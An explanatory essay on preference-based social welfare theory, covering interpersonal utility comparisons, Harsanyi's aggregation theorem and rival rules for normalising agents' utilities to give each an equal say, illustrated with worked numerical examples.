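# Equal-say and preference-based approaches to social welfare, and what they leave out about minds and feelings

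## What does it mean to give every agent an equal say?

A theory of social welfare ranks the situations a group might end up in by how well its members fare in them. The best-known example is utilitarianism, which ranks situations by the sum of individual welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, credit Leibniz with perhaps the first statement of utilitarianism and Jeremy Bentham with popularizing it. They add that its defenders long took for granted that welfare should be summed.

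Adding up welfare requires numbers, and a unit on one person's scale has to count as much as a unit on another's. Some theorists take the numbers from preferences, meaning what each agent wants and what it would give up to get it. An agent is anything that has preferences, ordinarily a person. To give every agent an equal say, these theorists rescale each agent's numbers so that no agent's preferences influence the total more than another's.

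### From preferences to numbers

Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, imagines a universe with two inhabitants. Chris cares only about building domino towers, and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. Suppose three outcomes are possible: a tall tower, a low tower as a compromise, and no tower. Chris ranks them in that order, and Dorothy ranks them in reverse.

The two rankings carry very little information. Both put the low tower in the middle, but Chris might find it nearly as good as a tall one or hardly better than nothing. We can find out which by offering him a choice between a low tower for certain and a lottery that yields a tall tower with some probability and no tower otherwise. He takes the lottery if the probability is close to 1 and refuses it if the probability is close to 0. At some probability in between, say 0.7, he is indifferent. If we score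 the tall tower 1 and no tower 0, the low tower gets 0.7 for him. Dorothy ranks the options in the opposite order, so we score no tower 1 and the tall tower 0. If she is indifferent between the low tower and a lottery with a 0.6 chance of no tower and a tall tower otherwise, her low tower gets 0.6.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this procedure works. In a common statement of their result, an agent's preferences must satisfy four axioms:

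- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it likes a first gamble at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third gamble into two others does not change which of the two it prefers.
- Continuity: if one gamble is better than a second and the second better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.

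An agent that satisfies all four has a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. (Expected utility is each outcome's number multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes.)

The function is not unique, because if *u* represents Dorothy's preferences, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. The constant *b* moves the zero, and *a* changes the size of the unit. Neither changes the ratios between gaps, so on every scale that represents Dorothy's preferences, the step from a tall tower to a low one is 0.6 of the step from a tall tower to none. Her ranking and these relative gaps make up her preference structure, which is all the theorem provides. Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, compares utilities with measurements of mass. No single number is the true number for how well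 off someone is, just as neither 1 nor 1,000 is the true number for the mass of an object that weighs one kilogram, or a thousand grams.

### What happens when one person's numbers grow tenfold

The choice of unit for mass is harmless because everyone weighs everything in the same unit. Chris's and Dorothy's utilities have no shared unit, and this matters as soon as someone adds them together.

| Outcome | Chris | Dorothy | Sum | Dorothy × 10 | New sum |
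|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tall tower | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low tower | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 6 | 6.7 |
| No tower | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Multiplying Dorothy's numbers by ten changes none of her choices. She prefers a low tower to an even chance of no tower or a tall one, by 0.6 to 0.5 on the original scale and 6 to 5 on the new one. If the chance of no tower rises to 80 per cent, she takes the lottery instead, by 0.8 to 0.6 on the original scale and 8 to 6 on the new one. An observer of her behaviour could not tell which scale was in use. Yet the option with the highest sum changes from the low tower on the original scale to no tower on the new one.

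Only the choice of unit for Dorothy's numbers can change which option wins. Adding 100 to each of her numbers raises all three totals by 100, so their order stays the same. But if her numbers are multiplied, the low tower wins only when the multiplier is between 0.5 and 1.75. Below that range the tall tower wins, and above it the option of building no tower wins.

The fact that both columns run from 0 to 1 doesn't make the first sum the natural one. Those endpoints come from the gambling procedure, which needs two reference outcomes and can use any two. Neither agent's choices establish that a 1 in Chris's column is worth the same as a 1 in Dorothy's.

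### Comparing one person with another

Tomasik settles the dispute by supposing that Dorothy holds her belief twice as strongly as Chris holds his, and he concludes that it is best to prevent the tower. Doubling Dorothy's numbers in the figures above narrowly gives the same result, since building no tower scores 2 and building the low tower scores 1.9. But the supposition that she cares twice as much adds information that is not in either agent's preferences over gambles. It is an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that something matters more, or less, to one agent than to another.

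People make such judgements all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist John Harsanyi (2008) describes a man with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert who wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. The man is comparing utility differences, or how much each friend would gain. If he asked which friend was better off to begin with, he would be comparing utility levels. Summing utilities requires only that differences be comparable, which is why Dorothy's extra 100 did no harm, while the utility version of John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off requires only that levels be comparable.

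Many economists have denied that either kind of comparison means anything. Harsanyi names Lionel Robbins, writing in 1932, as a very influential opponent. They object that each of us can inspect only our own mind and has very indirect evidence about anyone else's. Harsanyi answers that people's utility functions differ because of their genes, education and experience. If the same psychological laws govern how anyone with given traits responds to given circumstances, then there is a fact about what another person would get from the concert, and a friend's guess about it can be right or wrong. We know those laws poorly, so we make mistakes, but a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends the comparisons, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness.

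Harsanyi's answer seems to be a sound reply to the charge that such comparisons are meaningless, but it creates a problem for anyone who hopes to work from preferences alone, because the comparison depends on facts about a person's psychology that their ranking of gambles leaves out. It also becomes less reliable the more the person differs from us. Harsanyi expects significant errors about people from a very different culture, and he allows that there may be no way to tell whether the admirers of some esoteric abstract art really enjoy it or deceive themselves. Comparisons would presumably be even harder with minds less like ours than an art lover's.

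### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

By the middle of the twentieth century, the old view of social welfare as a sum of individual utilities had fallen out of favor. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) conceded that the naïve form of this view had not withstood the Pareto school's criticism, but he used his aggregation theorem to make a new argument for the sum.

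The theorem has three premises. The first two are that each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility, and that the moral ranking, which orders gambles for the group as a whole, obeys them too. The third is that the moral ranking satisfies ex-ante Pareto, which means that a gamble that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. It follows that the moral ranking matches a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person. Critics have attacked the Pareto condition and the independence axiom in particular.

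Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so two bananas can mark the top of the moral scale, at 1, and two coconuts the bottom, at 0. The question is how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry. Compare two coin tosses:

- In one, heads brings Ann her apple and Bob his strawberry, and tails brings both of them coconuts.
- In the other, heads brings Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails brings Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

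Ann and Bob each face the same odds in both tosses, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. The value of apple-and-strawberry must therefore equal the value of the apple for Ann alone plus the value of the strawberry for Bob alone. When Bob gets a coconut, only Ann's utility matters, so the apple contributes her utility for it, *a*, times a weight *w*. Likewise, the strawberry contributes Bob's utility for it, *s*, times his weight *v*. The total is *wa* + *vs*.

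The weight *w* is the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and *v* is the value of the reverse. Because two bananas score 1, the two weights add up to 1, but the premises don't constrain them further. To set them, someone has to judge how good it is for Ann to get her favourite while Bob gets what he likes least, because the Pareto condition doesn't rank options when one person gains and another loses. The weights in the dominoes example are also undetermined. Suppose we measure both agents from 0 to 1, as in the table, and divide the total weight between them. If Dorothy gets less than a third of it, the tall tower wins. From a third up to about 64 per cent, the low tower wins, and above that, building no tower wins. Harsanyi's assumptions are compatible with all three results.

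Because the unit of each utility function is arbitrary, a theorist can choose units that already contain the weights and write Harsanyi's result as a plain sum. This makes the weights easy to miss. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves 2016) accepts the resulting criticism that, even if each person's utilities track her welfare exactly, Harsanyi established weighted utilitarianism. Utilitarianism proper, which gives equal weight to equal welfare, requires a further step.

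An obvious candidate for that step is impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that adding this principle puts everyone's utilities on one common scale. But to apply it we must already know when Ann is exactly as well off as Bob, which is an interpersonal comparison. Harsanyi thought the theorem had force even for people who reject such comparisons, because a rational moral agent must act as if she made them. *Aggregation Without Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-Being* defends him here by treating the weights as dimensional constants. On this reading they work rather like conversion rates, turning each person's good into moral value without any claim that one person's good is larger than another's. That may well keep the theorem coherent, but somebody still has to choose the rates.

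### Wanting and feeling

Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* divides theories of it into hedonist, desire and objective list theories; the first two matter here. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, and Bentham measured both chiefly by their duration and intensity. Desire theories, also called preference theories, hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) stresses that the feeling of satisfaction is not what counts on this view.

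The usual test case is the experience machine, a device that would replace your real life with a blissful simulated one. Hedonists must hold that plugging in would make your life go better. Most people dislike the idea, and the main reason they give is that they want to do things in the actual world, not just have the experience of doing them. Tomasik gives another example, a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. He guesses that his own selfish preferences match his selfish hedonic desires about 90 per cent of the time, so hedonism and preference-based theories will often agree in practice.

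Hedonists and preference theorists disagree about what to look for in the domino dispute. A hedonist asks how much Chris would enjoy a tower and how much the sight of one would pain Dorothy. The intensity and duration of these feelings may be impossible to measure, but two minds could both have more or less of them, so the sum has an intended unit. Preference theorists can observe choices, which, as Tomasik points out, limit how far they can bend the figures within one life, whereas hedonists have great latitude in deciding how bad a given pain is. The preference theorists' advantage disappears between different lives, because observed choices don't establish a common unit. Even within one life, it isn't obvious that choices reflect strength of feeling.

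### Weights from preference structure alone

A theorist can avoid comparing minds by adopting a normalisation, a rule that sets the zero and unit of each agent's utility scale from that agent's own preferences. Range normalisation sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, while variance normalisation gives everyone's utilities the same spread. For Chris and Dorothy, range normalisation gives the first sum in the table, which favours the low tower. Two people who apply the same rule to the same preferences and outcomes get the same answer, whatever they believe about Dorothy's inner life.

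The rule gives agents an equal say by assuming, rather than showing, that Dorothy's best outcome matters as much as Chris's. Three complaints arise because the rule takes so little into account.

The range rule ignores how complex an agent is. A thermostat set to 22.5 degrees could take Chris's place. If it has preferences at all, it has a best and a worst outcome, and the rule stretches its preferences over the same interval as Dorothy's. Tomasik would give the thermostat some weight, but extremely little, because he thinks memory, thought and feeling make a system's preferences count for more.

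Range normalisation ignores how intensely agents feel. Tomasik describes an agent whose life has two possible outcomes, eating 62 cookies or eating 63. Another agent will either have a fulfilling life or suffer days of torture and then die. After range normalisation, the 63rd cookie counts for as much as escape from the torture.

Giving every agent an equal say also ignores power. If Dorothy can knock down any tower and Chris cannot stop her, she has little reason to accept a rule that gives him half the say. In Tomasik's account, political realists would give each agent whatever weight it could negotiate. He resists this idea because animals, babies and people not yet born would then count only to the extent that someone with power cared about them.

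## How are preferences turned into equal weights?

All normalisation rules follow one recipe. Take an agent's utility function *u*, subtract a baseline *b*, and divide by *s*, a measure of how far apart that agent's utilities lie:

normalised utility of *x* = (*u*(*x*) − *b*) / *s*

Do this for every agent, add up the normalised utilities for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

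The division removes the arbitrary unit. Multiplying Dorothy's utilities by ten also multiplies her spread by ten, so her normalised utilities stay the same. The subtraction removes the arbitrary zero, which never affected the choice. An agent's weight is therefore 1/*s*, and rules assign different weights only if they measure the spread differently. An agent who is indifferent among all the options has no spread to divide by, but this doesn't affect the choice, since such an agent would add the same amount to every total.

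*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) gives a practical reason for settling on one set of weights. It considers agents who act separately but each aim at a compromise among them all. If their contributions to each agent's utility add up, they must all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities. Otherwise they may miss changes that would help one of them without hurting the others.

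### From worst to best

Range normalisation uses the agent's worst outcome as the baseline and the distance from worst to best as the spread:

(*u*(*x*) − min *u*) / (max *u* − min *u*)

*Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) presents this rescaling as a convenient way to write down one person's preferences. It becomes an ethical rule only when someone adds the rescaled values across people, which economists call relative utilitarianism.

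Scaling everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1 is arguably fair because it puts the same limit on how much each agent can affect the totals. No agent can contribute more than one point to the difference between two options' totals, and every agent who isn't indifferent among all the options contributes a full point for at least one pair. Range voting has the same structure, since voters score each candidate from 0 to 1 and the highest sum wins.

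In *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, Pivato (2007) uses a variant designed for bargaining, in which the status quo replaces the worst outcome as the baseline. This also changes the divisor, which becomes the distance from the status quo to the best outcome the agent could get without leaving anyone else worse off than they are now.

Range normalisation has no obvious inventor. The economist Amartya Sen was already arguing against it in 1970, and Pivato credits Cao with an early derivation from axioms in 1982. In 1995, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that if utilities represent only the strength of preferences, range normalisation is the only way to compare them between people. Dhillon and Mertens, in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999), derived it from weakened versions of the axioms that Kenneth Arrow had used to prove that no acceptable rule can combine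 people's rankings.

Ted Lockhart proposed the same rule in 2000 for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. They may want to weigh how right an action is according to each theory, but the theories have no common unit either. His rule treats the most right action available as equally right on every theory, and does the same for the least right action. The mathematics is the same with theories in place of people, so much of the recent work on normalisation comes from the literature on moral uncertainty.

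### Using every outcome

Two outcomes fix an agent's weight under range normalisation, and the rest make no difference. Variance normalisation uses them all:

(*u*(*x*) − mean *u*) / (standard deviation of *u*)

The variance of an agent's utilities is the average squared difference between each outcome's utility and the agent's mean utility, with more probable outcomes given more weight. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives results with a variance and standard deviation of 1. Statisticians call these results z-scores and use them to compare quantities measured in different units, such as a child's height and reading age.

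Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, present variance normalisation as a new proposal and argue, with two proofs, that it captures equal say better than its rivals do. They reason that an agent's influence depends on how much its utilities typically differ between options, since the choice may seldom be between its best and worst outcomes.

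Range normalisation and variance normalisation can give agents very different weights. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely options, and two agents each have utilities running from 0 to 1. The first agent loves fifty of the options (utility 1) and hates the other fifty (utility 0), which gives a standard deviation of 0.5. The second loves one, hates one, and puts the remaining ninety-eight halfway between, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.07. Range normalisation leaves both agents' utilities unchanged, while variance normalisation doubles the first agent's and multiplies the second's by about fourteen.

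### Four options, two winners

A smaller case shows how the choice of rule can change the decision. There are four equally likely options.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Sum after range normalisation | Sum after variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.24 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.38 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents' utilities already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation changes nothing and A wins. Variance normalisation divides each agent's utilities by their standard deviation. Agent 1's utilities have a mean of 0.5 and each lies 0.5 from it, so their standard deviation is 0.5. Agent 2's have a mean of 0.275 and a standard deviation of about 0.42. The last column gives the totals after this division. Subtracting the means first would lower all four totals equally, so that step is left out. A gets 1/0.5 = 2 from agent 1 and 0.1/0.42,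 or about 0.24, from agent 2, for a total of about 2.24. B gets nothing from agent 1 and about 2.38 from agent 2, so B wins.

If A is chosen over B, agent 1 gains one point and agent 2 loses 0.9. B can therefore win only if a point for agent 2 counts more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much as a point for agent 1. Under range normalisation, their points count equally, so A beats B. Under variance normalisation, agent 2's points count about 1.19 times as much, so B beats A.

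Agent 2 gets this extra weight because three of its four utilities bunch together at or near the bottom of its scale, and only B stands out. Agent 1's utilities are all at one end or the other, which is as spread out as utilities between 0 and 1 can be. The standard deviation reflects this difference in spread, but the range doesn't. The two rules only narrowly disagree, since A would win under both if agent 2 had given it a utility of 0.2.

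Options that nobody would pick still affect the result. C is no better than A for agent 1 and worse for agent 2, and nobody prefers D to anything, but both affect the standard deviations. If agent 2 came to like D as much as B, agent 2's standard deviation would rise to about 0.48, its weight would fall, and A would win under variance normalisation too, even though neither agent had changed its mind about A or B. Dhillon and Mertens regard this kind of dependence as unavoidable. They argue that if preferences are the only evidence, any claim that one person prefers A to B more strongly than another prefers B to A must rely on how both people compare A and B with other alternatives.

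### Best against average

Another way to measure an agent's stake is to ask how much it would gain from getting its way, compared with an option picked at random. This is max-mean normalisation:

(*u*(*x*) − mean *u*) / (max *u* − mean *u*)

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised max-mean normalisation in 2013 as a challenge to Lockhart, asking why anyone should equalise the maximum and minimum rather than, say, the mean and the maximum. Stuart Armstrong took the idea more seriously. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, he points out that the divisor, the gap between the maximum and the mean, is the most utility that an agent ignorant of its own preferences would give up to discover them. Before the discovery it can only pick at random, which yields the mean on average, and afterwards it can pick its best option. Max-mean normalisation makes this discovery worth the same to everyone.

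In the four-option example, the rule favours agent 1. Agent 1 rates its best option 0.5 above its average, while agent 2 rates its best option 0.725 above its average, so agent 2 gets the smaller weight. A wins by 2.14 to 1.38.

Under this rule, reversing an agent's preferences can change its weight. If we reverse agent 2's preferences, its utilities become 0.9, 0, 1 and 1. The range and standard deviation stay the same, but the best option now beats the average by only 0.275, so agent 2's weight rises from 1.38 to 3.64. An agent who finds most options good and one terrible gets more than two and a half times the weight of an agent with the opposite preferences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject max-mean normalisation for this reason, and the rule does seem hard to reconcile with equal say.

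They also reject the mirror-image rule, mean-min normalisation, which divides by the distance from the worst outcome up to the mean. The rule goes back to Sen, who offered a version in 1970 to show that other rules had as good a claim to symmetry as range normalisation. His version gives the worst alternative 0 and scales each person's utilities to add up to 1 over all the alternatives. When everyone faces the same number of alternatives, this gives the same relative weights as mean-min.

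Besides variance normalisation, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues introduce two rules that pass the upside-down test. Mean absolute difference normalisation (MD) divides by the average gap between two options drawn at random. MADAM divides by the average distance from the agent's median option. The table sets the agent's worst outcome at 0 throughout, which doesn't affect the choice.

| Rule | Divisor | Agent 1's divisor | Agent 2's divisor | Total for A | Total for B |
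|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | max − min | 1 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Max-mean | max − mean | 0.5 | 0.725 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| Variance | standard deviation | 0.5 | 0.421 | 2.24 | 2.38 |
| MD | average gap between two random options | 0.5 | 0.388 | 2.26 | 2.58 |
| MADAM | average distance from the median | 0.5 | 0.275 | 2.36 | 3.64 |
| Mean-min | mean − min | 0.5 | 0.275 | 2.36 | 3.64 |

The totals can be compared only within a row. A wins under two of the rules and B under four, but that doesn't show B is better, since anyone could invent more rules.

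### Which outcomes count as possible?

Even range normalisation needs one input besides preferences, a list of outcomes from which to take the best and the worst. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) further develops an example from Pearce that shows how much the result depends on this list.

A planner must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. Under *x*, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. Under *y*, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If *x* and *y* are the only outcomes on the list, *x* is the best outcome for each of the four and *y* is the worst, so a difference of one toy covers their whole scale. *x* then gets four points and *y* gets one.

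If we add outcomes that the planner can imagine but not bring about, in which one of the four dies instead and all the others get 1,001 toys, death becomes the bottom of every child's scale. If losing a toy lowers a child's score by 0.001, *y* scores 0.999 for each of the four children and close to 1 for the fifth. The total for *y* is then almost 5, compared with 4 for *x*, although the children's preferences between *x* and *y* are the same in both calculations.

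Peitler and Schlag derive two versions of relative utilitarianism. One normalises over the menu, meaning the options now available, and the other over every alternative possible in the setting. Sen called the first kind of approach narrow and the second broad.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour the broad approach, partly because narrow rules can produce cycles. When there are only two equally likely options, every agent who isn't indifferent has the same gap between them after normalisation, under any of the rules in the table, so the sum amounts to a majority vote. Suppose one agent ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Offered the options in pairs, the group chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also object that a narrow rule makes every decision equally important to everyone. A decision about whether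 to lie may matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but a rule that normalises separately for each set of options ignores that difference.

A broad rule is much harder to apply. To know what an extra toy is worth to a child, the planner has to know roughly where it ranks among everything that could happen to that child. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are defining what makes a choice correct, which needn't be a practical method for choosing. That is a fair answer to the objection that the rule is hard to apply, but it doesn't settle which possible outcomes the list should include. If the list includes every conceivable number of cookies, an agent that values each extra cookie equally, however many it already has, has no best outcome.

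*Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) uses an intermediate list. Its proposed measure, FLAW, normalises utilities over the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no agent can be made better off without making another worse off. In the four-option example, this excludes C and D. Agent 1's utilities still run from 0 to 1, but agent 2's now run only from 0.1 to 1, so agent 2's weight rises to 1/0.9. A and B then have the same total normalised utility.

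### How likely is each outcome?

Every rule in the table except range normalisation uses averages, which depend on how much each outcome counts. These rules therefore need a measure over the outcomes, which is a set of weights that add up to 1 and usually represent probabilities. In the four-option example, each option had a weight of a quarter.

That assumption is easy to question. Someone might think C and D less likely to arise, because nobody wants D and C is never better than A. If A and B each have a probability of 0.4, and C and D each have 0.1, agent 1's standard deviation stays at 0.5 and agent 2's rises from about 0.42 to 0.46. Variance normalisation now gives totals of 2.22 for A and 2.18 for B, so A wins, although only the probabilities of the options have changed.

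The effect of counting every option equally depends on how one divides up the options. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong lists several difficulties for the idea of a random choice. If an agent brings about one option by producing a short string of symbols and another by producing a longer one, random typing will produce the short string more often, whatever anyone prefers. If one option leads to twenty further choices and another leads to none, it is unclear whether to treat them as two equal possibilities or as twenty-one. Duplicate options pose a similar difficulty, which a measure over the options can ease. If ten versions of D differ only in the colour of the paperwork, they can share D's quarter without changing any agent's weight, but somebody still has to decide that they are versions of one option.

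Armstrong proposes replacing the random choice with a random dictator. An agent is picked at random and chooses its favourite option, and the average result is the baseline. The divisor is then the difference between an agent's best outcome and what it could expect from this lottery. Options that nobody would choose no longer affect the baseline, so it doesn't matter how anyone labels or counts them.

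He describes the random dictator as well defined, but the result can depend on how an agent chooses between options it likes equally. Agent 1 likes A and C equally. If it would choose A when acting as dictator, A and B tie, and if it would choose C, A wins.

Armstrong himself raises the more serious worry that the method counts majorities twice. Suppose nine agents want one thing and a tenth wants another, and each has a utility of 1 for its favourite and 0 for the alternative. The lottery gives the nine what they want 90 per cent of the time, which leaves each of them 0.1 short of its best outcome, while the tenth agent is 0.9 short. Dividing each agent's utility by its shortfall gives every member of the majority nine times the tenth agent's weight, in addition to the majority's advantage in numbers. An agent's weight therefore depends on how many others agree with it, which seems strange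 for a rule meant to give everyone an equal say.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues instead propose taking the measure from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, meaning the probabilities that person would assign before taking any evidence into account. This keeps the weights from shifting whenever the decision-maker learns something, as they would if the measure came from current beliefs. With shifting weights, a person might choose one option while knowing that, having chosen it, they would wish they had chosen another. Their preferred broad version of range normalisation also needs the prior, because it equalises the expected range across all the sets of options the decision-maker might face.

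However, people may have different priors, and a social sum needs a single measure for everyone. The paper argues that anyone who combines the preferences of people with conflicting beliefs already has to choose one set of probabilities. That may be true, but then the weights don't come from the agents' preferences alone. Two planners who agree about what everyone wants can still assign different weights because they expect different things to happen.

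### A family of rules

Sen and Sepielli both suggested that choosing any one rule would be arbitrary because there are so many. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the idea of equal say can narrow the choice. One of their ways of making that idea precise also explains why several rules remain.

They start from an agent who is indifferent among all the options. Its utilities form a flat list of identical numbers, and it has no influence on the choice. Another agent's say can then be measured by how far its utilities lie from the nearest flat list. With four options, each list is a point in a four-dimensional space, and there is more than one reasonable way to measure distance there:

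- If distance means the largest departure on any single option, it equals half the agent's range, and equal say requires range normalisation.
- If distance means the sum of the departures, ignoring their signs, equal say requires MADAM.
- If distance means ordinary straight-line distance, which squares the departures before adding them, equal say requires variance normalisation.

These belong to an infinite series of distance measures, each with its own rule. The authors prefer straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but concede that it is not obviously the right one here. Their other approach measures an agent's say by its voting power, and leads to MD or to variance normalisation depending on whether it also counts how much the agent gains from getting its way.

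The four-option example shows why no rule can satisfy every measure at once. After range normalisation, each agent's best and worst outcomes are one point apart, but agent 1's utilities have a standard deviation of 0.5 and agent 2's only 0.42, so agent 1 has more say by the straight-line measure. Variance normalisation makes the standard deviations equal, but agent 2's best and worst outcomes are then 2.38 points apart, against 2 for agent 1, so agent 2 has more say by the range measure.

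## What arguments support equal weights?

A defender of equal weights has to say which rule produces them and what kind of claim it is. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* separates three possibilities. The rule might be a factual claim, for example that the distance from worst to best is the same for everyone. It might be a requirement of fairness that holds even if the distances differ, so that a "utility monster", someone with enormously strong preferences, can't decide everything. Or there may be no fact about how the distances compare, and the rule is just a reasonable way for people to reach agreement. Most of the arguments below make more sense as arguments about fairness or agreement than as evidence about the facts.

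### Range normalisation from axioms

The axiomatic case starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951. Arrow wanted a rule that turns individual rankings into a complete and transitive group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and doesn't always copy one person's ranking. He also required independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how its members rank those two. No rule satisfies all these conditions when there are three or more options.

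*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) illustrates how much Arrow's independence condition excludes. Two agents compare three options. One option is worth 1 to the first agent and 0 to the second, another is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second, and a compromise is worth some number α between 0 and 1 to both. The compromise is nearly worthless to both agents if α is 0.01 and satisfies both almost completely if α is 0.99. Both agents rank it second in either case, so the independence condition requires the group to treat the two cases alike. If we add up the utilities instead, the compromise gets 2α and each of the other options gets 1, so the compromise wins whenever α is above 0.5.

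Dhillon and Mertens avoided the impossibility result by weakening Arrow's conditions, especially this one. They call an option redundant if some lottery over the other options would suit every person exactly as well. Under their replacement condition, people's attitudes to redundant options must not affect how the group ranks the rest. The compromise is redundant only if α is exactly 0.5, so at other values the group may take α into account.

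Brandl extends their theorem to people who also disagree about probabilities, and the extension makes it easier to see what each condition contributes. Leaving the disagreements about probability aside, its conditions are:

- Faithfulness: if nobody has any preferences, neither does the group.
- Continuity: small changes in people's preferences don't make the group's ranking jump.
- Monotonicity: suppose the group is indifferent between two gambles, and one member doesn't care about anything. If that member comes to prefer the first gamble, so does the group.
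- Independence of redundant alternatives, as above.
- Anonymity: if people swap preferences with one another, the group's ranking stays the same.

Faithfulness, continuity and monotonicity together imply that the group maximises a weighted sum of utilities, in which each agent's weight depends only on its own preferences. Adding independence of redundant alternatives makes each agent's weight constant, whatever its preferences, once everyone's utilities are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Ann's weight could still be five times Bob's, but anonymity rules this out by making all the weights equal.

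Peitler and Schlag derive the same rule with a shorter argument. They call an option comparable if each agent is indifferent between it and some lottery over the other options. The lottery can differ between agents, so comparability is broader than redundancy. In the version of their theorem that normalises over the menu, adding or removing a comparable option must not change how the group ranks the others.

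We can now add one special option for each person, as good for that person as their best option on the menu and as bad for everyone else as their worst. These options are comparable, so adding them changes nothing. Swapping Ann's and Bob's preferences would have the same effect as swapping the labels on their special options. The group's ranking may not depend on who holds which preferences or on how the options are labelled, so the group must be indifferent between the two. On scales from 0 to 1, Ann's special option contributes only her weight and Bob's contributes only his, so the weights are equal. We can then remove the special options, which again changes nothing.

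Variance normalisation is also anonymous, but adding or removing a comparable option can change how it ranks the others. In the earlier four-option example, D was comparable because it was the worst outcome for both agents. With D included, variance normalisation chose B over A by 2.38 to 2.24. If we drop D and recalculate the standard deviations, A beats B by 2.34 to 2.22. Anonymity makes the weights equal on some scale, but we need an independence condition to make that scale the range.

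To prove the theorem, Peitler and Schlag also assume at least 2*n* + 4 possible options for *n* people. They show that with fewer than 2*n* + 1, other rules satisfy the same axioms. For two people, these thresholds are eight and five. Chris and Dorothy's universe has only three possible outcomes, so the proof does not apply to it.

These theorems compare what a group should do across many imaginable sets of preferences. Other derivations hold everyone's preferences fixed, so they need an axiom that compares people more directly. The economist Uzi Segal proposed one in his 2000 paper *Let's Agree That All Dictatorships Are Equally Bad*. He considers ways of dividing a stock of goods, including distributing none of it. A dictatorship gives one person everything and the others nothing. If all dictatorships are equally bad, then moving Ann from nothing to everything must count for as much as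 doing the same for Bob, so they get equal weights when each person's utility is scaled from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

Edi Karni derived equal weights in 1998 using an axiom of impartiality. In his framework, each person can receive a different lottery, so a planner can weigh a gain for one person against a loss for another. Under his rule, the planner in the fruit example is indifferent between giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut and giving Ann the coconut and Bob the banana. The moral values of those two allocations were the weights *w* and *v*, so *w* = *v*. Karni and John Weymark added another derivation with fixed preferences in 2024.

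The proofs differ a good deal, but all of them contain the judgement that it makes no moral difference who gets their best outcome while the others get their worst. Segal assumes it almost outright, and Peitler and Schlag derive it from conditions that look weaker. The axioms are therefore useful for working out what a believer in equal weights is committed to, but less useful for persuading someone who thinks Ann has more at stake than Bob, since that person will reject the judgement.

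### An option nobody would choose

Arrow considered range normalisation in 1951 and called it "extremely unsatisfactory", as *Quantifying Inefficiency* recounts. He objected that an option nobody would choose can change the result. In the new example below, the last two columns give totals after range normalisation.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Total without D | Total with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
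| A | 10 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| D | −30 | 0 | – | 0 |

Without D, both agents' utilities span ten points and B wins. D is terrible for agent 1 and no better than A for agent 2, so neither would propose it. But adding D makes agent 1's utilities span forty points, so each point counts for a quarter of what it did before. Moving from B to C previously lowered agent 1's normalised utility by 0.4 and now lowers it by only 0.1. The move still raises agent 2's by 0.3, so C wins. Variance normalisation also switches from B to C when D is added.

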